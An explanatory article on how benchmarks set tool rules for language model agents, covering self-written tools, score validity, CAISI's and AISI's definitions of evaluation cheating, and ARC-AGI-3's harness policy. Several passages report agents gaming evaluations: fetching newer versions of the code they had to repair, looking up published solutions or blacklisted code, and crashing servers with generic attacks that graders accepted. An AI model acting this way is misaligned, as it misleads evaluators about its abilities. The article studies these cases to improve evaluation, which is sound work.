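# Tool rules for language model agents, self-written tools, and the validity of benchmark scores

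## Agents, tools and what a benchmark score claims

A language model agent is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, together with software that lets it act as well as write. It can run commands, edit files, search the web or operate an application, sometimes for hundreds of steps without human intervention. Developers and outside evaluators measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a procedure for scoring the results. Depending on the benchmark, the agent may have to fix bugs in real software, complete hacking exercises, answer questions that take long web research, or play unfamiliar games and work out the rules by playing.

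An agent's score on any of these tests depends a good deal on its tools, so evaluators have to decide which tools it may use. That choice was fairly simple when the tools were things like a calculator and a search box. But an agent that can run code can also write new tools during the test, and evaluators disagree about what its score means when it does.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent, and other agents follow much the same pattern. Suppose the task is to repair a small function that should return the median of a list of numbers. It works for lists of odd length, but for lists of even length it returns the upper of the two middle numbers instead of their average.

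1. The software around the model assembles a prompt, which contains general instructions, a description of each available tool and the text of the task.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final message or a request to call a tool. Here it produces a request to run the project's tests.
3. The software runs the tests and adds the output to the prompt. One test has failed: for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 the function returned 3, and the test expects 2.5.
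4. The model reads the longer prompt and produces its next request, to open the file that holds the function. Further requests follow, to change two lines and to run the tests again, and each result joins the prompt in turn.
5. The tests pass. The model produces an ordinary message with no tool request in it, which ends the loop and submits the work. The benchmark's grader then runs its own tests on the changed file.

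The model produces only text. When some of that text has the form of a request, other software carries the request out or refuses it. An evaluator can enforce a rule about tools when that software handles the request.

A *tool* is a program or service that the model can call during a task. The median example needs only a shell, which runs typed commands; other common tools are code interpreters and web search. The *harness*, which some sources call a "scaffold", is the software that gives the model its task and tools, manages its memory and executes its actions, including tool calls. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness by its control over what the model sees, how its actions run and when the episode ends. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excludes the files under repair and the standard for success from the harness.

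A *trace*, also called a transcript or trajectory, is the full record of one run, including every message, tool call and result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome using the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may write at the end that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A correct outcome, in turn, shows little about how the agent reached it, so an evaluator has to read the trace to find out.

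A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment that limits what an agent's actions can reach. For the median task, it might hold a copy of the project and have no network connection. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that sandboxes also make runs easier to reproduce and audit. A sandbox may not cover every tool. Bolin writes that the sandbox in Codex applies only to the shell that Codex provides, and that tools a user connects from outside have to enforce their own limits. An agent that is said to have run "in a sandbox" may therefore have used some tools outside it.

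A benchmark score measures a model and its harness together, and the harness can affect it substantially. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repair, on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. The six leading models were within 4.9 points of one another on the standardised harness. These figures come from leaderboards rather than a controlled experiment, so other differences between the runs may account for part of the 9.5-point gap, but they make it hard to treat the score as a property of the model alone. People use the same score to judge the model, to track the field's progress and to choose which agent to deploy, and Zhang and colleagues argue that only the deployment reading is well defined. The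 survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists tool privileges among the details that should be reported with any score.

### Where an agent's tools come from

An agent's tools most obviously come from the list that the evaluator supplies through the harness. Bolin prints a sample list from Codex with four entries: a shell and a planning tool that come with Codex, a web search that OpenAI's API provides, and a weather forecast tool from a server that the user has connected. The model receives this list before it produces its first word, but the list can change during a run because connected servers can announce new tools.

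An agent with a shell and a network connection can also fetch or install tools, for example by downloading a numerical library. Agents at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, used the internet most often to download software packages, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. The documentation for SWE-bench Verified, another benchmark of software repair, gave no clear preference on internet access. By reading traces that other evaluators had posted, CAISI discovered that it had been running the benchmark with internet access while they ran it without, so scores under the same benchmark name had come from agents that could download software and agents that could not.

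An agent can also write its own tools. A *self-written tool* is a program that the agent writes and then calls, within one task or across several. In the median task, the agent might write a ten-line script that generates random lists, works out each median by a slow but reliable method and compares the results with those of the repaired function. Fu and colleagues distinguish the infrastructure that a system provides from the code that agents create and run on their own initiative, such as regression tests, temporary tools and reusable skills, and they consider the agents' own code relatively underexplored. Much of this code disappears when the task ends, as *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026) notes of several tool-making systems, but *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes others that archive their tools for later tasks.

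In practice these sources overlap. An agent may download a library and write fifty lines of its own around it. The same command may also fetch either a tool or an answer. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported on a search of CAISI's past traces for cheating. They found agents that had used a package manager, a program for installing software, to obtain a newer version of the code they had to repair. Such cases were rare. Together with runs in which agents viewed newer code online, they made up at least 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified logs. But a rule that permits "installing packages" without further detail does not distinguish this use of a package manager from ordinary installation.

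### What a list of tools leaves open

The survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the code interpreter as a "meta-tool" because an agent can use it to make other tools as needed. Even if an evaluator's list of supplied tools contains only a code interpreter, there is no obvious limit to what the agent can do.

If the sandbox has a network connection, the agent can write a short program that requests web pages and picks out the relevant text, which gives it a search tool that isn't on any list of its tools. Hamin and Edelman found something similar on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, where some agents used their coding tools to look for published solutions online. For a logic puzzle, the agent can write a solver that tries every combination. For a game, it can write a simulator based on its understanding of the game so far and try thousands of moves there before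 making a real one.

Cutting off network access stops the search program from working, but the solver and the simulator can still run because they need only processor time. The evaluator could prohibit them in the written rules or disable code execution. However, many benchmarks test programming, and an agent has difficulty repairing software it cannot run.

A ban on all self-written tools would not work either. It would cover the script that checks the median function, and even a one-line command that counts the words in a file, which no evaluator is likely to object to. A program's length seems the wrong criterion. The rule should depend on whether the program does the part of the work that the test exists to measure, and an evaluator can only judge that after deciding what the test is for.

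### One answer, several routes

*Validity* is the degree to which a score supports the claim about ability that people draw from it. An invented task shows how tools affect validity. The task is to find how many ways twenty dominoes can cover a board four squares wide and ten squares long, where each domino covers two neighbouring squares. The answer is 18,061.

An agent with no tools can get there by reasoning. Write a(n) for the number of ways to cover a board of length n. Then

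a(n) = a(n−1) + 5a(n−2) + a(n−3) − a(n−4).

Starting from 1, 1, 5 and 11 for lengths zero to three, the rule gives 36, 95, 281, 781, 2,245, 6,336 and 18,061 for lengths four to ten. The difficulty is in finding the rule rather than in the arithmetic, so a correct answer reached this way is fair evidence that the model can do combinatorics.

With a code interpreter, the agent needs no rule. It can write a dozen lines of code that place dominoes in every possible way and count the full boards, and the program will finish almost at once. The answer then shows that the model can turn a question into a correct program, which is probably the more useful ability for most practical purposes. With web search, the agent can find the number in a published table, and the answer shows that it can search and recognise what it has found. The answer is 18,061 in each case and earns the same point.

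The sequence has been in print for a long time, so the model's training text may well have included it. If it did, an agent could produce 18,061 from memory even with all its tools removed, and its trace would contain no tool call to show where the number came from.

Something similar happened on AutoLab, one of the benchmarks that Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* The task concerned sorting networks, fixed series of comparisons that put any list of a given length in order. The agent submitted a published network of 60 comparisons and received full marks, although its trace contained no independent search for one. The task itself had identified the published network, so the benchmark seems more at fault than the agent. Shao and colleagues still count the score as misleading because it lacked what they call protocol validity, which requires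 that the ability under test remain necessary for earning the score. They note that ordinary search or file access can make that ability unnecessary without breaking any explicit rule.

NIST, the US standards institute to which CAISI belongs, takes a similar view. Under its guidance, evaluators judge for measurement purposes whether a solution went against their intent, regardless of what the model understood or meant. They therefore have to know their own intent in some detail. A brute-force count of domino coverings is good evidence that an agent with a computer can answer counting questions, but poor evidence of combinatorial reasoning. Whether the test should have included an interpreter depends on which of these claims the evaluator wants to make.

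Evaluators tend to hold one of three main views on what a fair test should permit. Some would test every model through the same minimal interface, with tools off by default, so that differences in score come from the models. Others would test each model with the software its developer built for it, since people will use the model that way and a bare interface may hide much of what it can do. A third group would let agents write their own tools and get credit for them, because it considers making a tool part of the ability worth measuring. Part of the disagreement is empirical: whether self-written tools change what a score measures, how permitted tools let agents reach the answers, and whether agents follow written rules that they are able to break. The rest is about who should control the tools that agents make.

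## How benchmarks set their tool rules

A *tool rule* specifies which tools, resources or uses of them a benchmark permits or forbids. Designers publish some rules in the paper that introduces the benchmark, where evaluators can read them but the agent normally can't. They put others in the prompt. Some rules exist only as a setting of the harness or the sandbox, such as a disabled network connection, and outsiders may never learn of them. Hardly any rules mention tools that the agent writes itself.

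### What a tool rule can govern

The simplest rule fixes which tools the agent gets. According to its website, SWE-bench compares systems in two ways on SWE-bench Verified, its set of 500 software repairs. The full leaderboard accepts any kind of system, including ones that make several attempts at a repair and review them. In the "bash-only" comparison, every model works through the same small harness, mini-SWE-agent, with only a shell. The website labels this "No tools", although the agent can still use the shell to write its own. Even in this comparison, results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable, because version 1 extracts commands from the model's text and version 2 uses formal tool calls.

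Supplied tools can also affect which tasks an agent solves. In *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 40 critical web application vulnerabilities from the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). They compared three harnesses, including a team of specialised agents that had a ready-made program for testing one common class of database flaw. When the agents received no description of the vulnerability, 68% of the team's successful attacks consisted of reading the database, compared with none of those by AutoGPT, a general-purpose harness. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the ready-made program.

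A benchmark can allow, block or filter network access. A blacklist bans particular sites and leaves the rest of the web open, whereas an *allowlist* names the only sites, programs or commands that an agent may use. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), agents must reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers by writing all the code themselves. They may browse the internet but may not use the sites on each paper's blacklist, which includes the original authors' code and any online replications. Starace and colleagues ban this material because they want to measure the ability to write and run complex experiments from scratch, not the ability to use existing research code. They found that 10 of 646 runs had used blacklisted material, and they scored those runs zero.

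*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) instead tested agents with and without web search. The benchmark contains 40 hacking exercises in which the agent has to find a secret string, the "flag". On the best of three attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the exercises with a shell and 20% with web search added, while GPT-4o fell from 17.5% to 15%. Each of these changes amounts to a single exercise. Both models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about how search would affect a current agent.

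Benchmarks often enforce rules about files through their setup rather than by prohibiting actions. In Cybench, the agent may read, change and run its local copy of a vulnerable program, but in the exercise the paper works through, that copy contains a dummy flag and the real one is on a separate server. PaperBench hides the grading rubric from the agent. On SWE-bench Verified, the scoring software typically restores the original test files before grading, as CAISI notes, so an agent gains nothing by editing them.

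Limits on time and cost vary widely. Cybench allowed 15 rounds of action per exercise, and CVE-Bench allowed 30. PaperBench sets no limit but encourages researchers to report what their agents used. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gave agents up to 24 hours for each of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website for data science contests. GPT-4o earned a medal in 8.7% of attempts with that limit and in 11.8% with 100 hours. The longer runs also allowed up to 5,000 candidate solutions instead of 500, so time may not account for the whole gain.

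Such limits also affect self-written tools, although nobody seems to have set them for that purpose. Writing and debugging a tool uses up rounds, and an agent with 15 rounds can spare fewer than an agent with 24 hours. The Cybench agent's context also held only its initial prompt and its last three rounds, so the text of a program it wrote in round 2 was gone by round 6. The file might still exist, but the context would mention it only if the agent had kept a note of it in its later responses.

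Human help is harder to define. In Cybench, people broke each exercise down into a series of questions that lead towards the flag, and evaluators can run the benchmark with or without them. Without the questions, GPT-4o solved no exercise that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, but with them it solved one that had taken 52 minutes. CVE-Bench similarly has a "one-day" setting, in which the agent receives a published description of the vulnerability, and a "zero-day" setting, in which it doesn't. Under PaperBench's rules, developers should supply login credentials for online services, because opening accounts is not among the skills being tested. MLE-bench asks developers to report any full or partial solutions that they put in the prompt, and its log checker flags agents that call another language model for help.

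The published rules do not cover what an agent may keep between tasks. MLE-bench includes seven extra competitions, and PaperBench two extra papers, on which people can develop their agents without tuning them to the test. But an agent could save a data-cleaning program during its tenth MLE-bench competition and reuse it in the eleventh without breaking any of the benchmark's listed rules. Its score on the eleventh would then depend partly on earlier work, while an agent that started each competition afresh would have to write the program again.

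### The rules side by side

The last benchmark in the comparison, Humanity's Last Exam, consists of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, describe the questions as resistant to simple internet lookup, but that description does not forbid searching. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which uses the exam to study how stable models' reasoning is, treats it as a closed-book test with no external tools. Model developers commonly publish two scores, one without tools and one with web search, code execution or both.

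The table follows each benchmark's own paper or website, except that the closed-book rule for Humanity's Last Exam is *ReasonBENCH*'s reading.

| Benchmark | Tools and network | Main prohibitions | Time and cost | Self-written tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Full leaderboard: any system. Bash-only: one shell and one harness for all models. Overview page gives no internet setting | None on the overview page; submission instructions are separate | None on the overview page | No mention on the overview page |
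| Cybench | Any shell command in a Linux container; web search as a separate condition | No banned tools or sites among the main experimental settings | 15 rounds, or 5 per guided step; token limits | No mention in the main settings; the shell makes them possible |
| CVE-Bench | Depends on the harness | Attacking anything except the given website; guessing passwords by brute force | 30 rounds | No mention in the list of disallowed attacks |
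| MLE-bench | Any method; developers should report internet access | Writing predictions from the agent's own knowledge; viewing solutions online | 24 hours in the designers' runs | No mention by name, but a separate predictive model must produce the answers |
| PaperBench | Any harness; browsing outside the blacklist | Original authors' code; other blacklisted sites | No limit | No mention in the rules; the submission is the agent's own code |
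| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | None | All external tools | Evaluator's choice | Ruled out along with all other tools |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Evaluator's choice | Evaluator's choice | Evaluator's choice | Possible if the evaluator offers code execution |

Only the closed-book version of Humanity's Last Exam clearly rules out self-written tools, because it bans all tools. The other benchmarks' rules don't mention self-written tools, and in most cases this is probably not an oversight. Five of these benchmarks test programming, hacking or machine-learning work, where people routinely write small programs, so a designer in 2024 or 2025 had little reason to ask whether such programs needed their own rule.

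MLE-bench goes furthest in the other direction by forbidding agents to type predictions into the answer file from their own knowledge. They have to produce the predictions with a separate model. Chan and colleagues adopted this rule to stop agents from recalling answers memorised in training and to make sure they do some engineering. In practice, agents must write and run a program, so the rule comes close to requiring a self-written tool.

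CVE-Bench bans brute-force password guessing. An agent would normally write a short script for this, since guessing thousands of passwords one request at a time is impractical. The ban therefore rules out some self-written tools because of what they do, but the agent may write others. Zhu and colleagues also gave the important accounts random passwords to discourage such attacks.

### How CAISI rewrote a rule

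CAISI runs its own non-public version of CVE-Bench. The agent is told about a known vulnerability and has to exploit it to cause a particular effect on a test server. In its old prompt, CAISI told agents that they could use only the information, files and machines it had provided. It also said that it would monitor them and that they would "fail the interview" if they tried to look up public exploits or more details of the vulnerability online.

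Taken literally, the first part of this rule forbade agents to download the source code of the software they were attacking. Human vulnerability researchers often do this, and CAISI considered it reasonable and realistic for an agent to do the same. Agents that ignored the rule or interpreted it loosely therefore had an advantage over those that obeyed it. CAISI warns that an evaluation with ambiguous rules may measure how readily models ignore or exploit the ambiguity, as well as the skill it was meant to test.

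CAISI's new rule allows agents to download and inspect the source code of the target software. It forbids them to look online "(or through any tool)" for further details of the vulnerability, such as a published analysis or working exploit code. Because the rule forbids obtaining certain information, it applies equally to a search tool on the evaluator's list and to one that the agent wrote itself.

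The old prompt also left it unclear whether agents could write and use ordinary scripts. A script that an agent writes to send test requests to the server is not one of the files the evaluator provided, though presumably nobody at CAISI meant to forbid it. The new rule doesn't mention scripts either, but it removes the ambiguity because it no longer limits the agent to what it was given.

CAISI also added a rule that the agent must use the described vulnerability to cause the effect. Some agents had crashed servers with generic attacks unrelated to the vulnerability, and the automatic grader had accepted these crashes. According to NIST, at least 4.8% of the logs from the internal benchmark contained such a success. Under the new rule, an attack of this kind still ends the task, but CAISI judges the attempt a failure.

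The original CVE-Bench is more permissive on this point. An agent succeeds if it achieves any one of eight standard goals, such as making the website unresponsive. Zhu and colleagues describe a run in which AutoGPT received a description of one flaw but succeeded by exploiting a different, easier one. The same run would count as a failure under CAISI's new rule. Both ways of scoring make sense. A real attacker would use any way in, so the original benchmark is closer to measuring whether an agent can break into a website, while CAISI's version measures whether it can turn a given vulnerability into a working attack.

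The new rule still requires some judgment. It lets the agent download source code but not look up further details of the vulnerability it is supposed to exploit, and source code often comes with notes on past changes that can contain such details. Someone reading the trace would have to decide which of these the agent was doing, though there is much less room for doubt than before. CAISI reports that the revised prompts also led to fewer false alarms when it searched traces for cheating. It now puts rules in clearly labelled blocks, keeps hints out of them, and aims to state all the rules it intends to enforce and no others.

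### Settings that nobody wrote down

A rewritten prompt helps only the evaluator that uses it, and evaluators may choose different settings when a benchmark leaves them open. The documentation for SWE-bench Verified allows runs with or without internet access, and CAISI ran it with access while others ran it without. CAISI turned the internet on so that agents could install the software packages the tasks required. Other evaluators could reasonably have turned it off because the tasks use real past repairs, and anyone can find the corrected code online.

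Evaluators also differ in the harnesses they use and the tasks they run. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research organisation Epoch AI tests models on 484 of the 500 tasks with its own harness, which it upgraded significantly in February 2026. Including the other 16 tasks could change a score by up to about three percentage points, in the extreme case where an agent passed or failed all of them. The harness upgrade could easily have a larger effect.

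CAISI wants the developers of each benchmark to specify in its documentation what the agent should have access to, including whether it should have internet access, and which rules the prompt should contain. Evaluators could then configure their tests and write their prompts to match, and would know what to look for in the traces. If the specification were public, other researchers could propose changes when someone discovered a new loophole.

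For MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues instead ask developers to report the model, harness, hardware and running time, whether the agent had internet access, and any other important departure from the benchmark's set-up. Readers can then see that two scores come from different conditions, but not how much of the gap is due to those conditions. A common specification would remove that uncertainty, but it would also commit everyone to a condition that may suit some purposes badly. CAISI itself accepts that full internet access is sometimes the most realistic way to measure the most a model can do. Cybench's separate web-search condition suggests a compromise in which the benchmark specifies two settings and evaluators state which one they used.

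Specifications would need version numbers, because designers also change what counts as success. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which tests hacking agents that revise themselves, reports that version 2.0 of CVE-Bench fixed problems with the validity of the original evaluation, and that version 2.1.0 replaced one of the accepted goals with a different one. It also lists a score of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, published in February 2026, on version 1.0. That score is not directly comparable with scores from version 2.1.0.

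CAISI doesn't discuss self-written tools in its proposal, but a specification would be an obvious place for rules about them. Two or three lines could state whether the agent may write and run programs, whether it may keep them for later tasks, and what it may not use them to do.

### Two meanings of "forbidden"

Even a good specification won't cover every route to a high score, so evaluators need a way to decide whether an agent that took a route it doesn't cover has cheated. Two government bodies that test AI models define cheating differently.

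Under CAISI's definition, published by NIST, a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it, "solving the task in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement". A model can therefore cheat without breaking an explicit rule. NIST's *Background* page describes a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as an important but separate issue.

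*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), counts an action as cheating only if it meets two conditions. The rules must expressly forbid the action or it must fall outside the task's scope, and the action must serve to reach the goal through a shortcut, workaround or unintended solution that the task was not meant to permit, or should not permit. AISI's use of the word does not necessarily imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

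Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a public software library and searches the web. Its shell can reach the internet, and no rule mentions searching.

If the agent reads the library's manual and then writes the repair itself, neither definition gives much reason to object. Programmers read manuals, and the score still reflects an ability to repair software. If the agent instead finds the published repair and copies it, CAISI's definition makes this cheating, because the evaluator wanted to know whether the agent could produce a repair and has learned only that it could find one. AISI's definition requires more interpretation. No rule disallowed the search, so the evaluator has to decide whether copying the repair was out of scope, and can hardly do so without considering what the task was meant to permit. AISI lists searching the internet for solutions among the common forms of cheating,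 so the two bodies would probably agree, though AISI would rely partly on the evaluator's intent.

CAISI's and AISI's definitions of cheating differ over a run in which the agent searches for the published repair, finds nothing and then fixes the bug itself. The agent's score is valid, so it has not cheated under a literal reading of CAISI's definition, although CAISI refers elsewhere to "unsuccessful cheating". AISI counts attempts, and its monitoring software labels individual actions as well as whole runs, so it could record an attempt to cheat here even though the attempt contributed nothing to the result.

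A rule that is too broad can produce the opposite disagreement. Under CAISI's old CVE-Bench prompt, an agent that downloaded the target's source code broke the rules. Under AISI's approach, an evaluator could flag the download, at least if it counts as a workaround. CAISI considered it a legitimate way to do the task and faulted the rule instead.

The evaluator's intent is the better guide to whether a score means what they take it to mean. But the agent can't read that intent, and other evaluators may not share it. For example, an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can get a known bug fixed by any ordinary means, including finding the existing repair, would count the copied repair as a success, while an evaluator with a different purpose might reject the same trace. Evaluators can also adjust their intent after the test to fit a result they like or dislike, unless they write it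 down beforehand. AISI's emphasis on scope and explicit rules gives the agent something it can follow, which matters more when testing whether an agent will respect limits in real use.

Both definitions apply whether the evaluator supplied the search tool or the agent wrote it. If the evaluator had not provided a web search tool and the agent had written its own program to find the published repair, CAISI would still ask whether the score measured the ability to repair software, and AISI whether the action was within the task's scope. The evaluator may have left out the search tool because it didn't want agents to search, or equally because it expected them to use the shell.

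## The case for one minimal interface with tools off by default

If the evaluator also withholds the shell, the missing search tool is no longer ambiguous, because the agent has nothing to build one with. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, tests commercial models in roughly this way. It runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks to find out how far AI systems are from general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It withholds tools largely because of that aim, and its reasons are clearest in ARC-AGI-3, which it released in March 2026.

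### What ARC-AGI-3 asks of a player

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 small video games. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the design, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and each turn presses one of a few keys, undoes the last move or selects a cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help. The player has to work out by experiment what the keys do and what counts as winning, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures so that general knowledge would be of little use.

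The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models, which means sending the games to the companies' servers, and it keeps the last 55 for a prize competition.

To measure how efficiently people learn the games, the foundation paid members of the public to play them at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people played each game without instructions, and the foundation accepted a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this standard.

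The score counts moves. For each level, the human baseline h is the number of moves that the middle player needed, among those who completed the level. A model that completes it in a moves scores

min(1.15, h/a)²

If the baseline is 10 moves, a model that needs 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count more, with weights from 1 to 5 in a five-level game. A model that matched the baseline on the first three levels, took twice as many moves on the fourth and never finished the fifth would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%. A further cap stops a model from making up for unfinished levels by completing the others in very few moves. The foundation adjusted these rules soon after the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described an earlier version, in which the baseline was the second-best of the ten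 players and a model got no extra credit for beating it.

The score counts only moves that affect the game, not reasoning or tool calls. With a code interpreter, a model could rehearse its moves in a simulator without a penalty. The human players could also think before they moved, but they had nothing like a simulator. A benchmark that penalized computation would have less reason to forbid an interpreter.

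### Why the foundation withholds tools

One argument for a single minimal interface is that it makes models easier to compare. In the set-up the foundation described at launch, every model gets the same short prompt, which states that the model is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that it will have its whole reply available on the next turn. If one provider's model also had an interpreter and another's had a better memory system, nobody could tell how much of a difference in score came from the models. The 9.5-point gap between two harnesses with the same Claude model on SWE-bench Pro suggests that such additions could matter a good deal.

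Even with a common interface, models differ in how long they reason and what that costs. ARC Prize caps a run at $10,000 in its *Official Testing Policy*, but the cheapest run in its report on OpenAI's current flagship model, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, cost more than $17,000.

The foundation's main objection to harnesses is that they can bring a person's knowledge of the games into the score. As an extreme example, it released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves, without understanding any of the games. A subtler harness might tell the model what kinds of puzzle to expect, and the person who wrote the harness would then deserve some of the credit for the score. The official leaderboard therefore ignores results on the public games. NVIDIA reports that AVO, its own agent system, scores 100% on them, but the replay program gets the same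 score, so that result alone can't show whether AVO understands the games.

The foundation also cites an experiment as evidence that specially built harnesses don't generalise to games their builders haven't seen. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. With a harness from a team at Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, where it had scored 0% without one. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The Decoder reported the result as a contrast between a known game and an unfamiliar one.

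But the foundation itself says that neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers worked on. The harness seems to have transferred very well to one new game and not at all to another, so these results only weakly support the conclusion. The Duke harness also let the model run its own Python code to look through its past moves. Some of the improvement may have come from that general-purpose tool rather than from the researchers' knowledge of the games.

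The argument about human knowledge is even weaker against tools that the model writes during the test, because nobody who has seen the games helps write them. ARC Prize itself reports that Tufa Labs, which won a milestone prize in the 2026 competition, found that hand-crafted tools made its model play worse and that letting it improvise worked better.

The case against self-written tools depends more on the comparison with people. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own tools for each game when ARC Prize tested it in a harness with code execution. Because the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad, ARC Prize treated those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Chollet argues more generally, according to The Decoder, that if ordinary people can handle a new task without instructions or tools, a general intelligence shouldn't need special help with it either.

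The conditions are still not identical for people and models. The official interface lets a model carry written notes from turn to turn, although a person's memory serves much the same purpose. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) attributes performance on ARC-AGI-3 mainly to perception rather than planning. If that is right, people may have an advantage because they see a coloured picture, while a model reads a grid of numbers. The foundation disagrees, and points out that models with the right harness have done well on the same input.

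Even so, the comparison is a good reason to withhold an interpreter when testing how quickly a model can learn something new unaided, but not when testing how well it would do the same task at work, where it would normally have an interpreter.

The foundation also fears that web search could leak semi-private games, because a model looking for help would have to describe the game in its queries. The foundation requires the companies whose models it tests to retain no data, but a search could pass the material to others who have not agreed to this. This is a strong reason to switch off search, but not to switch off an interpreter without a network connection. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* describes how agents in the prize competition play hidden games inside a sandbox with no network access, and the Tufa Labs agent writes code as it plays.

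### What the policy permits

Under its current policy, ARC Prize enables no additional tools, including code execution, for the model by default. If it does enable any for an evaluation, it commits to saying so in the configuration file it publishes for the model.

An earlier wording, which a participant in an online discussion quoted in March 2026, called for extremely generic and minimal prompts. It excluded client-side harnesses (those that run on the tester's side, not the provider's), hand-crafted tools and tailored model configurations. Taken literally, this ruled out tools that somebody had prepared for the test, but left it somewhat unclear whether a model could use tools it wrote itself. The current wording is clearer because, under it, models don't get the interpreter they would need to run such tools.

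These restrictions apply to ARC Prize's own tests of commercial models. Outside developers can submit a complete system, including the harness, and the foundation verifies a few exceptional ones on the semi-private games. Those systems may use the internet and call external services. The foundation audits their code and rarely accepts a system that sends data to a service it doesn't trust. The foundation also runs a community leaderboard for harness research. At launch, it planned to show self-reported scores there, with a warning against reading them as progress towards general intelligence. It has since stopped displaying them because it has no reliable way to check them.

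### The dispute over Symbolica's harness

A dispute about harnesses began almost as soon as ARC-AGI-3 came out on 25 March 2026. That day, Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported an unverified score of 36.08% on the public games. The company had run Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness based on Agentica, its own software for building agents. A coordinating agent assigns work to other agents and receives short summaries from them, but never interacts with the game directly. The system completed 113 of 182 levels and 7 of the 25 games for $1,005. Symbolica compared this with a score of 0.25%, at a cost of $8,900, for Opus without the harness.

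In the Hacker News thread *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, lairv noted that using a harness kept the result off the official leaderboard, but that the harness's makers said it wasn't specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told people to read the prompts, which Symbolica had published. A former Agentica developer, who had not worked on the ARC-AGI-3 agent, answered that Agentica was general but its connection to any particular application had to be specific. The developer described the project as an attempt to give the agent a simple and efficient way to play, "short of telling the agent any solutions".

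People who had looked at the prompts disagreed about what they contained. One thought a person had worked out the games and explained them to the model. Another found general advice about playing games but nothing specific to any of the 25 games.

Chollet and Symbolica seem to have been talking about different parts of the system. Agentica is general in that it works for other tasks. A month earlier, Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) reported results with it on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of static puzzles. But someone still had to write the prompts and game controls for ARC-AGI-3. The foundation's definition of overfitting covers any harness that contains strategies specific to ARC-AGI-3, and even one whose tools a person chose for the benchmark. By that standard Chollet was right, and the former developer more or less conceded this.

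Symbolica's scores for each game provide some evidence on whether the harness was also tuned to particular games. Three of the games, FT09, LS20 and VC33, had been public since a preview in 2025, and Symbolica's approach had already solved all three before the launch. The other 22 were new. If the harness had been tuned to the preview games, the agent should have done better on them than on the rest. It averaged 34.0% on the preview games and 36.4% on the new ones. These scores show no sign of tuning to familiar games, though three games are a small sample and their scores range from 7% to 78%.

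The agent also scored 69% on TR87 and 0.2% on BP35, the two games in the foundation's Duke example. So two separately written harnesses, both running Opus 4.6, did well on TR87 (or a variant of it) and failed on BP35. The difference probably comes more from the games than from what either group of authors had seen.

Symbolica's comparison with Opus alone was less sound. The 0.25% matches the score that The Decoder reported from the official launch tests, which used semi-private games, while Symbolica's score came from the public ones. Critics pointed out that the foundation's paper called the public games materially easier. ARC Prize's current policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set, so the mismatch may not have favoured Symbolica. Whichever set is harder, the two scores can't show how much the harness added, because they come from different games.

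In lairv's thread, falcor84 argued that the foundation didn't need to exclude harnesses, because an overfitted one would do badly on hidden games anyway. This objection is reasonable for a harness that contains solutions to known games. It is weaker for one that contains advice about the whole benchmark, such as how to explore an unfamiliar grid, because the hidden games share the format and the advice would help there too. The foundation would then be crediting the model with some of the harness author's insight.

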